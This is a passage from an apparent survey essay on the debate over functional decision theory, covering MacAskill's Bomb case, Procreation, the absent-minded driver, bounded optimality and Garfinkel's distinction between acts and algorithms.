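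MacAskill supports the first two steps by collecting passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares measure success. Sometimes they compare the agents who follow each theory, the average result of facing one problem repeatedly, or results in possible worlds that the agent is not in. Most often, he thinks, they are asking which theory would bring an agent the most utility over a lifetime. That is a question about decision procedures, and MacAskill doubts that FDT is the answer. Nobody could carry out its calculations from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules. The best procedure also depends on the surroundings, since any other theory would be better to follow in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake.

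The charge is stronger against the argument for FDT than against FDT itself. FDT's formula ranks acts, and it could be the correct standard for them even if Yudkowsky and Soares argued for it badly. To show that it is not the correct standard, critics need a case in which it selects the wrong act.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's case, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. She learns from a note beside the boxes that the predictor did predict this and so put the bomb in the left box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

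Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that she pay the $100, but FDT recommends that she take the left box. If her function's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced "left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100.

Let *D* be the dollar loss she would consider as bad as burning to death. The table gives her losses as someone would calculate them before the prediction and as she can calculate them now.

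| Choice | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | D × 10^−24 | D |
| Right | $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction, being someone who takes the left box is better if *D*, the dollar value she places on her life, is less than 10^26, because the expected loss of *D* × 10^−24 dollars is then less than $100. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected loss is 10^−17 dollars. Once she has seen the bomb, taking the left box is worse unless she values her life at less than $100.

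FDT's recommendation depends on how reliable the predictor is. If *D* is $10 million, the two policies are equally good when the predictor errs once in 100,000 cases. If it errs more often, FDT recommends that she pay.

The story does not specify what the simulated woman saw, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that this matters. If she saw an empty left box, she sensibly took it. In that case, a real woman who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and even under updateless decision theory she should take the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) repairs the case by making the prediction about what she would do on seeing a bomb. It also replaces the $100, which is of little use to the last person in the universe, with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, though this hardly changes the calculation.

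A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought that people's reactions to the example depended too much on its horror. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although anyone who drives across town to save $100 takes a far greater risk. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT then recommends the left box whenever the predictor errs less than 10% of the time, and a person who sees the fine in that box and takes it anyway loses $900 more than she needed to. Accepting that loss is much less obviously absurd than accepting the bomb.

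### When a good policy contains a bad act

The two columns of the table disagree because of an unusual feature of the problem. The expected value of a policy is

P(bomb | policy) × (value of what the policy does on seeing a bomb) + P(no bomb | policy) × (value of what it does otherwise)

In most problems, the probability of getting into a situation does not depend on what the agent would do there. The best policy then consists of the best act for each situation, so evaluating policies beforehand gives the same answer as evaluating acts when the time comes. In Bomb, however, an agent who would respond to seeing a bomb by taking the right box has a probability of nearly 1 of seeing one, while an agent who would respond by taking the left box has a probability of 10^−24.

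One of MacAskill's examples overlooks that a policy can make the agent's choice depend on what she learns. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, had explained that FDT is supposed to maximise expected utility by the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. MacAskill replied that someone who had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would then have to choose avocado. Demski answered that, even by her earlier expectations, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. What she would order has no effect on what she likes, so evaluating policies by her earlier probabilities and evaluating acts by her current ones both favour hummus.

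In his essay, MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which people who are certain what each act would bring them should choose the act that brings them the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. But the hitchhiker who pays his driver also violates it, since he is already home and would be better off keeping the money. Someone replying to a later critic on LessWrong treats the hitchhiker's case as similar to Bomb but less contrived. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore cannot accept the principle, and people who already think paying is irrational have a reason to reject FDT without considering Bomb.

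Even so, Bomb is a harder case for a defender than the hitchhiker. The hitchhiker's disposition got him out of the desert, but the woman who sees the bomb has gained nothing from her disposition to take the left box, because the predictor misread her. Gauthier's revised view, on which an act is rational only if acquiring the disposition behind it has benefited the agent, does not support taking the left box. Only his original view does, and it also implies that the man on the island should die over a coconut.

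### The son of a functional decision theorist

Schwarz had used milder examples, including one where a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks refusing would be insane, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He uses his other case, Procreation, to challenge the claim that FDT agents do better.

A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He is glad to exist, and would be even if he were miserable. If FDT's output were "no children", his father would probably have had none and he would not exist. So under FDT he should have children.

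Suppose he values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 10 and never having existed at 0, and that his father followed FDT with probability *q*. Under FDT, having children is worth 10 and not having them is worth 100(1 − *q*), so he should have children if *q* is above 0.9. A causal decision theorist with the same father has no children and gets 100.

In Bomb, a parent choosing the woman's decision theory before the prediction could reasonably choose FDT for her, but nobody who wished the son well would choose it for him, because his decision theory has no effect on whether his father had children. FDT gives him the worse life because it evaluates a function's output wherever the function is in use, including in other people. Following FDT is therefore not always good even for the agent who follows it, which counts against the claim, in the first step of the charge, that FDT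 agents get more utility.

According to *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong, considers the case unfair because the father follows FDT whatever the son follows, so a son who rejects the theory benefits from a father who accepted it. Heighn prefers a version in which father and son follow the same theory. Causal decision theorists then tend not to be born, while functional decision theorists live with a utility of 10. This restores an advantage to FDT only if one counts the people who never exist, and the man making the choice already exists.

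Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz asked what "depends" means here. If it refers to evidence, evidential decision theory often does better than FDT. If it refers to causation, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the result also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot affect. Schwarz found a reading on which FDT usually wins, but he thought that reading was made to fit the theory.

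Demski agreed that the paper should have done better on this point and offered a setting in which the claim is exact. The problem is drawn as a game with one player, a tree of chance events and choices that shows what the player knows at each point. Under FDT, the player aims for the policy with the highest expected value from the start of the tree. Causal decision theory also requires each later choice to be the best one from that point on. An unfair problem can't be drawn as such a tree, because the tree has no place for rewards based on the player's theory. This gives FDT's defenders a precise measure of success, but they and the critics disagree about whether acts should be judged from the start of the tree.

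### One standard for acts and agents

MacAskill thinks causal decision theorists can keep what is attractive in FDT without accepting its verdict on Bomb. He proposes what he calls global expected utility theory, under which the right thing of any kind we can evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. The idea is adapted from global consequentialism in moral philosophy, which applies the same standard directly to acts, motives and rules.

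In Newcomb's problem, on the causal version of the theory, the right act after the prediction is to take both boxes, but the right kind of person to become before the prediction is a one-boxer. MacAskill would not call the one-boxer's choice "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

In Bomb, the theory would have recommended that the woman become a left-taker while the predictor was still alive. Now that no one will predict her choices again, the best disposition for her is a disposition to take the right-hand box, which is also the best act. She faces no conflict at the moment of choice unless she made herself a left-taker and can't change back.

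MacAskill claims that global causal decision theory "can get everything we want", but it can get only the benefits that a change of disposition would cause. He says that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if one will face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, or if others can tell what one is like. Neither condition holds for someone who faces a single dilemma against a copy made yesterday, so under the theory she should defect and has no reason to become a cooperator first. Soares and Fallenstein's self-modifying agent likewise has no reason to start cooperating with a copy made from a scan taken yesterday.

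*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* adds a case involving a coin. A predictor asks someone for money after the coin lands tails. After heads, the predictor would have paid her a larger sum, but only if she was the kind of person who pays after tails. With an ordinary coin, she could have gained by becoming such a person before the toss. But if the "coin" is a mathematical fact she already knows, such as a digit of π, heads was never possible, so evaluating her dispositions by what she now knows gives no weight to the reward. An updateless agent pays anyway. It is far from clear whether this difference shows a defect in MacAskill's theory or in the updateless agent, because there are doubts about how such an agent should treat mathematical facts.

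Demski found a more awkward problem for MacAskill. If anything can be evaluated, so can the output of an algorithm on given inputs. Changing that output would change both what the predictor's simulation did and what the woman does. Demski concludes that, judged as an output, "left" is best in Bomb even by MacAskill's own theory. The woman would then have opposite verdicts on her act and on the output, although for her, producing the output and doing the act are the same event.

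### Whether the prediction can be held fixed

Demski's point leads to the most direct defence of FDT, that the act cannot be judged apart from the function because it is one instance of the function's output. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) explains this with a calculator. Someone who predicts that it will show 76 for 34 + 42 is right because the prediction and the display both depend on the addition function. In the same way, the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Heighn (2022), in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, concludes that the woman in Bomb is mistaken to treat the prediction as fixed. Whatever she decides, the predictor's model of her decided the same.

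This describes the usual Newcomb problem well, where the agent does not know what the prediction was. It is less convincing once she has read the note and knows that the model produced "right". If she then takes the left box, her act is the rare one that does not match the model's output. A defender can still say that the function's output is "left" and that the model was faulty, but this gives her no reason to expect the box to be empty.

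Schwarz noticed that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at cases where nobody performs it. FDT rates refusing to pay a blackmailer highly because people who would refuse seldom receive a threat, and so seldom have to refuse one. He recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing such cases as what would happen if the agent refused. They are asking what would happen if FDT's output were "refuse", and they need an argument that the answer is relevant to whether an agent should refuse a threat that has already arrived.

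MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning there, but the same function if it has the opposite meaning. Nothing inside the machines determines which meaning the sign has, so he thinks that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation.

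Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied that one need only match up the outputs that matter in the problem. If the agent's simulation answers in French, "une boîte" corresponds to "one box", and the difference matters no more than a difference in power consumption. This deals with the calculators, but it doesn't help much with a predictor who uses a different algorithm that merely resembles the agent's, as all predictors of human beings would. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that without an account of such resemblances, FDT gives no verdict even on Newcomb's problem.

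MacAskill raised a related difficulty about predictors who use cruder evidence. If Scots tend to take one box and the English both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where people come from. FDT then apparently recommends taking both boxes, though Newcomb's problem was supposed to show that one should take one. Demski and several other defenders accept that verdict, since choosing differently would not change anyone's nationality. MacAskill complained that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also thought it implausible that a tiny change, from a physical process that merely correlates with the choice to one that barely counts as a prediction, could reverse what a person ought to do. This second objection is weak, because any theory that picks the option with the highest value can switch abruptly, just as a traveller who wants the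 cheaper of two similar hotels switches when one price rises slightly above the other.

### The unlucky branch

Other replies admit that the woman in Bomb will die for nothing and deny that this counts against FDT. Demski compares her to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then complained that the bet was bad. An editor of the FDT literature who posts as Vaniver compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers of a crashed plane foolish for boarding it. If a trillion trillion people faced Bomb and all took the left box, about one would burn, whereas if they all took the right box, each would lose $100.

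Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should specify a definite method for getting agents into it, and should then judge agents by how well they do under that method. Under the method in Bomb, hardly any agents who take the left box face a bomb. On this view, describing the woman's situation while setting aside how she came to be in it changes the problem.

But the woman still has a choice to make, unlike the gambler and the passengers. The comparison would be closer if one of the passengers had a parachute. In that case, the fact that boarding was a good bet would not be a reason to leave the parachute unused. Demski's best answer is that being someone who would use it costs $100 in almost every case where the plane would have landed safely.

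Vaniver illustrates this disadvantage with a coin toss. A player who calls the toss correctly is to receive $2 from a predictor, and one who calls it wrongly is to pay the predictor $1. But the predictor pays only players who would pay if they lost. A player who reliably pays gains 50 cents on average. A player who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would keep the dollar after losing, and so never receives the $2. As with the hitchhiker, critics can agree that it is better to be the first player and still deny that it is rational to hand over the dollar. Schwarz thinks a theory can be adequately tested by how well people who follow it do in a range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". The second player does better by that test, because the choice of whether to pay arises only after a lost toss, when the second player keeps the dollar and the first hands it over. Schwarz admits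 that he cannot prove his test is the right one.

One of Schwarz's readers argued that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictors are perfect. If a blackmailer never threatens anyone who would refuse, anyone who receives a threat can infer that she will not refuse. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors to be very reliable but fallible, so all his cases are possible.

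Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who, thirty years later, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. The predictions are 99.9% accurate. Suppose that waking has a value of 1,000 and losing the leg a value of −100. People who would cut off the leg can expect about 899, and those who would not can expect 1. FDT therefore recommends cutting off the leg, and nearly everyone who follows the theory has to do it, so defenders cannot dismiss the case as improbable. The case is closer to the hitchhiker's than to Bomb, because being disposed to cut off the leg has given these people thirty years of life. A defender can say that they lose the leg in exchange for those years. But unlike the driver, the predictor receives nothing, and no promise was made to anyone.

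### Possibly being the simulation

Some defenders argue that the woman should take the left box because she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking the left box keeps the bomb out of the real left box. Neal uses similar reasoning to reconcile causal decision theory with taking one box. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the example can specify that the simulation is not conscious, in which case the woman knows she is not the simulation. Besides, a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to someone else.

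Dai had already conceded much of the second point in 2019. Someone who is selfish in the ordinary sense could reason that if she is a simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, the left box will burn her, so she should take the right one. Updateless decision theory cannot endorse this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and cannot mark one person in a history as "me". It therefore makes an agent care about its copies as much as about itself. Another commenter objected that such a person would have wanted to commit beforehand to taking the left box. Dai answered that she could reply that she had not done so, and the commenter agreed that taking the right box would then be rational. Dai thought this was a problem for applying the theory to people, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for using it to design AI systems,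 which need not have them.

### Theories that agents would replace

Demski's remaining argument is that the rival theories do not recommend their own use. In many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, causal and evidential decision theorists who could choose a procedure for later problems would choose FDT over their own, while functional decision theorists would keep FDT. In Demski's view, separating acts from procedures clarifies this argument but does not answer it. The best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts, so a theory that endorses one of these and rejects another is mistaken.

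The critics do not accept that the levels have to agree. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, also by Bentham's Bulldog, says that nobody disputes that one-boxers do better on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational, not what kind of agent to be. This is Parfit's position, and defenders of FDT who reject it need a reason that does not assume FDT. Requiring the levels to agree is not obviously such a reason, because FDT itself fails that requirement in a world that punishes its followers.

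Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on what might happen to her. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. If his daughter might have the gene, he would hope to hear that she followed evidential decision theory, because she would then not smoke. A commenter objected that her decision theory could not affect her genes. This is true, but it counts against the test that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. Her not smoking would be good news because it would suggest that she lacks the gene, but it would not benefit her. What one would be pleased to hear about a person is therefore a poor guide to how that person should choose.

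Schwarz points out that changing what agents care about can also secure many of FDT's benefits. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if the woman also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so a causal decision theorist with these feelings has nothing to gain by confessing. Likewise, one who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will receive few threats. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem hardly ever arises.

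### Who has moved

FDT reached a philosophy journal in 2020 with Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presented it as a solution to counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. Publication did not persuade academic decision theorists. Bentham's Bulldog first wrote in an essay that Levinstein was the only one who accepted FDT, then corrected the essay to say that he does not and that none do.

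On the other side, Demski has withdrawn one argument. MacAskill had objected that FDT needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, and Demski replied that causal decision theory needs one too, because physics is ultimately mathematics. Someone pointed out that a physicist can describe a system mathematically and ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. Demski agreed that the argument as it stood was not enough. Neither this nor Dai's concession about selfish people amounts to giving up the updateless approach.

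The largest change is in how some sympathisers describe the dispute. *You're Not One "You"* attributes much of it to people talking past one another. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes treating FDT's distinctive advice as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance not to pay blackmailers, so the essay recommends making a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. In Bomb, someone who has made this commitment takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that doing so is irrational. The essay does not present this as the deepest account, but argues that it gives nearly all the same advice as FDT without the claims that critics find incredible.

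On that description, the critics are right about which act is rational, and FDT's advice remains useful as a plan for becoming someone who will not always act rationally. But FDT and a theory of commitment differ about a person who never made the commitment. Under FDT, she should still take the left box. A theory of commitment implies only that she would have done better to commit herself earlier. With the bomb in front of her and no more predictors to come, she has no reason to start now.

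## Whether the distinction survives for an agent identical to its algorithm, 2019 to the present

The woman who faces the bomb can wish she were a different kind of person and still ask what to do now. Some writers doubt that a program has two such questions to ask. Levinstein and Soares describe agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, combined with credences and utilities, and Demski holds that the best procedures should lead to the best acts. Put together, these claims suggest an argument that criterion and procedure collapse into one for any agent of this kind:

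1. An agent is its decision algorithm.
2. Its acts are that algorithm's outputs.
3. So an agent that does something the right algorithm would not output is running a wrong algorithm.
4. What a wrong algorithm outputs, where the right one would have output something else, is not right.
5. So no act can be right unless the right algorithm would output it.

The argument is appealing partly because it would provide a single standard. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposed that people should make commitments that sometimes require them to act irrationally. A commenter objected that this gives up too early on a more elegant account, in which people should always do what is rational. The author replied that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments.

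The fourth step is the hardest to defend. An algorithm could be the best one overall without giving the best output in every case, just as the straight line that best fits a set of points may pass through none of them, so that at each point some other line does better. The first two steps are also less secure than they look.

### Functions, programs and runs

Russell and Subramanian distinguish two things that "algorithm" might mean here: the program that a machine runs and the agent function, or rule for acting, that results. Different programs can produce the same function, and one program can produce different functions on machines of different speeds. A program therefore determines an agent's acts only in combination with a particular machine. The function determines them by itself, but it is a mathematical object that neither spends time deliberating nor receives payoffs.

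A run of a program, unlike the program itself, happens once, in one place, and things happen to it. In Bomb, the predictor's simulation and the woman may be two runs of one algorithm, but only the woman can burn. She has a reason to care what both runs do if she is the algorithm, but not if she is this run and selfish. So the claim that an agent is its algorithm already assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish.

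Schwarz noticed a related choice in how functional decision theory (FDT) is formulated. To consider a different act, the agent supposes that the theory itself gives a different output, in which case everyone in history who followed it would have chosen differently too. He asked why she shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses that act in this problem. Some possible agents do choose it, so the supposition is not a mathematical falsehood. It would preserve her connection with a predictor who had studied her. But it would apparently remove the connection between the son in Procreation and his father, who followed the same theory, so the son would lose the reason FDT gives him to make himself miserable.

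It may also be unclear which algorithm an agent is. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's calculation, and then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy. Demski agreed that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account, but also thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it runs, so people who share this view of the mind need facts about computation anyway. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that there are no such facts, but it doesn't show that they identify a single computation for each brain, which the first step requires.

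### Faults, coins and learning

Suppose a Newcomb predictor reads, without error, the code of a robot programmed to take one box. The robot has a worn motor, and once in a hundred games its arm grabs both. The opaque box is always full because the prediction depends only on the code. The robot usually gets $1,000,000, but when the motor fails it gets $1,001,000.

One could say that the arm's movement was not the robot's act, just as a spasm is not a person's act. This preserves the claim that acts are outputs by refusing to call anything else an act. A commenter on MacAskill's essay defended a similar view about the gene that causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. The commenter argued that once a theory is mathematically specified, a procedure with an urge to smoke is a different procedure, and it makes no sense to ask what the theory would do if it had the urge. The same commenter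 thought it reasonable to look for theories that suit agents who are unsure of their own dispositions, since people are in that position all the time. Such theories would also suit a robot with a worn motor.

Randomising creates a different difficulty, because the algorithm then outputs a probability instead of an act. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, imagines a driver who will come to 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each there is a 0.1 chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket for failing to stop costs 20. Wear on the car grows with every stop, and stopping *K* times costs a total of 1.1^K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. But a driver who cannot remember what he did at earlier signs cannot follow this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, and always skipping has an expected cost of about 70. If he skips each sign with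 probability 0.1, the expected cost is about 27.4, which is lower than either.

At every sign, then, the forgetful driver's program can output either stopping or skipping, and the collapse argument rules out neither. Even if he skipped all 35 signs, which is extremely unlikely, each skip would be an act the program could output.

Icard also describes a machine that watches a coin being tossed and must always have a guess about the coin's bias. The coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. The machine has only two memory states, one for each guess. Without randomising, the best it can do is guess 99% until it first sees tails and then guess 90% for ever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly more often than chance after 500. The best randomising machine has about a 3% chance of returning to 99% each time it sees heads,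 and after the first few dozen tosses it is right at least 77% of the time. It sometimes returns to 99% when 90% was correct, so its new guess is wrong even though no two-state machine has a better rule for guessing.

If an agent learns, its algorithm might be its learning rule or the policy it has learned so far. Someone who often eats at the same restaurant may do well to order an unfamiliar dish that will probably be worse than the usual one, because the experience will improve later orders. A good learning rule can produce that choice, but a policy of ordering whatever now seems tastiest would not. If the agent is its current policy, it becomes a different agent whenever it learns something. If it is the learning rule, some acts count as right even though it expects to enjoy them less than an alternative.

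### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting causes more trouble in a problem that game theorists know as the absent-minded driver. A motorway has two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver knows that when he reaches an exit he will not remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability *p* at any exit he comes to, his expected payoff is

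4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the payoff is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

No plan without chance does as well. Always leaving gets 0 and always continuing gets 1. Tossing a coin at home to choose between those plans doesn't help, since the expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. In ordinary expected utility theory, a random choice is never better than the best of the options it mixes. Icard explains that this reasoning fails for agents with limited memory, because their randomised behaviour may not be a mixture of anything they could do without randomising. He traces the observation about forgetful players to Isbell's 1957 work and mentions Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 discussion.

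The dispute concerns what the driver should think when he reaches an exit. Three trips under his plan bring him to the first exit three times and to the second exit twice, on average. So he might reasonably believe that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders the plan and looks for the best probability *q* of continuing, both here and at any later exit. From the first exit the expected payoff is 4q − 3q², and from the second it is 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. The average is

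0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

which is highest when *q* is 1/3. The new plan seems to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for the old one. Yet he has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn, and a driver who always used 1/3 would average only 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

One way out is to say that he controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. His choice at the other exit is either past or still to come, so he should assume that it follows the old plan. If he is at the first exit, continuing is then worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. The two acts compare as follows:

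continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

They are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

In the other solution, the driver chooses for both exits at once, because the same program runs at each. He should then count trips instead of arrivals. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so being at an exit is no evidence about which kind of trip he is on. The value of *q* is therefore 4*q* − 3*q*², as it was at home, and 2/3 is again the best choice. The mistake in the puzzling calculation was to combine control over both exits with odds from counting arrivals under the old plan.

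Both answers support the same plan, but they disagree about what the driver controls, as causal decision theorists and defenders of FDT do about Newcomb's problem. On the first answer, though, the standard for acts and the standard for programs still have different content. The standard for acts permits him either to leave at this exit or to continue. It supports continuing with probability 2/3 only indirectly, because a driver who continued with any other probability would have a reason to do something else. If he always left, for example, he would know that he was at the first exit and that continuing just this once would get him 4. The standard for programs ranks 2/3 above every other probability, and it would do so even for someone who had no opinion about which exit he was at.

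### The best output and the best policy

A program that never forgets, randomises or breaks down can still receive more than one input. Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. People who see a million dollars in the second box get $1,001,000 if they take both boxes and $1,000,000 if they take only the second. People who see nothing in it get $1,000 if they take both and nothing if they take only the second. So "both" is the better output for either input. But people whose algorithm outputs "one" nearly always see the million, so that algorithm is better before the input arrives.

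Even if an agent is identical to its algorithm, that does not tell us how to evaluate the algorithm's output. The right algorithm could be the one that gives the best output for each input, or the one with the highest expected value before any input is received. The fourth step of the collapse argument holds on either reading, but on the first it supports taking both boxes.

Demski chooses the second and evaluates the output on a given input by the expectations that held beforehand. MacAskill's objection that nobody could carry out FDT's calculations all the time matters much less if the question is only how to respond to one situation, rather than which procedure a person should run from day to day. Vaniver, who also defends FDT, concedes that considering everything connected with an act, instead of only what lies downstream of it, needs a justification, and that the case for doing so has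 been less compelling than it should be.

The same gap appears in discussions of human commitment. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of these arguments first distinguish evaluating actions directly from evaluating deliberative procedures, and then argue that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure. Someone defending a program needs an argument for that second step as much as McClennen did.

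A limited program's outputs also depend on one another. Schwarz asked whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem can hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. This would happen in a program with very little memory. Suppose a machine has room for only one rule about demands for money, either "always pay" or "never pay", and everyone it meets can read the rule. It expects to be stranded once, when a ride would be worth $10,000 after paying the driver, and to meet five potential blackmailers who would each take $1,000 from a payer and leave a refuser alone. Always paying gains $10,000 − $5,000 = $5,000 and never paying gains nothing, so the best program pays blackmailers. A machine with room for a second rule would refuse them, because paying is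 a bad policy for blackmail considered alone.

### When the environment reads the program

Bounded optimality is a standard for just such limited programs. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the environment responds only to what the agent does, so a predictor who inspects the program requires an extension. Let E_l be the environment as it is when the machine runs program *l*. The best program is then

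l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E_l, U)

If the predictor inspects the program before filling the boxes and is right 99% of the time, a program that takes one box earns $990,000 on average and one that takes both earns $11,000. A program can take one box without containing any decision theory. If the offer lapses after one second and FDT's calculation takes five, a one-line program that always takes one box will earn more than a program that runs the calculation first.

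How the predictor works also matters. A predictor that simulates behaviour gives the same score to any two programs that would behave identically, but one that reads their code can treat them differently, as CliqueBot does when another program's code contains an extra space.

Russell and Subramanian also attribute an older result to selecting programs instead of actions. In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power always defect in equilibrium. Neyman showed in 1985 that if each player is instead a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an essentially cooperative equilibrium. Defecting in the last round would still give a player a higher payoff than cooperating.

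Bounded optimality therefore ranks a one-boxing program higher, and a causal decision theorist who installs the program before the inspection will agree. But the definition applies to programs and does not determine which act is right. Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, taking both still yields $1,000 more, so anyone who wants to call taking both wrong needs another principle.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposed that the right act in a problem is whatever would be done by the agent that causal decision theory recommends building for it. This criterion requires only ordinary causal claims, since building a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box. It resembles the rule-consequentialism of the philosopher Brad Hooker, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the rules. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*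 identifies a similar academic theory, Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which people should act as they would have bound themselves to act.

The proposal has two problems. First, as the commenter recognised, it depends on what the imagined builder knows. A builder who already knows that the box is full would build an agent that takes both boxes. Second, if the imagined builder has to work with a real machine, the mail sorter's misreading of a smudged 7 becomes the right act, because the best program for that machine produced it. Imagining an unlimited machine avoids this result, but the standard is then no longer bounded optimality.

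The ranking of programs is open to dispute when the prediction is made before the program is written. Suppose the predictor filled the boxes last year, after studying the programmer and guessing which program she would write. If she holds the contents fixed while comparing programs, the one that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more, but if she lets the contents vary with the program, the one that takes a single box earns more. She has to choose between these comparisons before she can apply the formula, and causal decision theorists and their opponents disagree about which to use.

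### Garfinkel on acts and algorithms

Shortly after MacAskill's essay, Ben Garfinkel made a similar point about measuring success in *Realism and Rationality* (2019). He complained that writers on LessWrong use "decision theory" sometimes for a claim about what people should do and sometimes for an algorithm. One can ask how well an algorithm performs, given a precise enough measure, but he thought it made no sense to ask this about a normative claim.

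He argued that the two do not correspond in any simple way. Suppose a causal decision theorist is choosing an algorithm for an AI system that will face many Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself. She would not choose one that always acts as causal decision theory recommends. And if a person can have brain surgery that commits her to taking one box before she meets a perfect predictor, every sequence of acts open to her includes at least one that the theory does not recommend.

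An algorithm's performance also depends on which change one imagines. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two defectors get 1 each. If only one had been born a cooperator, she would have got 0. If both had been, each would have got 2. Garfinkel saw no obvious way to proceed except to list the comparisons and say which algorithm wins each.

In replies to comments, he answered three questions about a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem. Given that she takes one box, she is likely to receive a million dollars. She would get more if she took both boxes while the contents stayed the same, but not if she had been born a two-boxer. He thought nearly everyone agrees on these answers, so any remaining factual disagreement between the two sides must be about what she should do.

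Garfinkel was sympathetic to the view that there are facts of this further kind, but not certain of it. Someone who denies them could reject the contrast between right acts and good procedures, because on their view no act is right or wrong. But they couldn't then accept the collapse argument, which concludes that FDT identifies the right acts.

Defining the right act as the one that winners choose does not help either. Garfinkel gave the example of a lottery ticket that costs a dollar and has a one in a billion chance of netting the buyer a billion and one "win points". Buying it maximises expected winnings, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. The discussion continued in November 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took questions and commenters linked to both Garfinkel's essay and MacAskill's.

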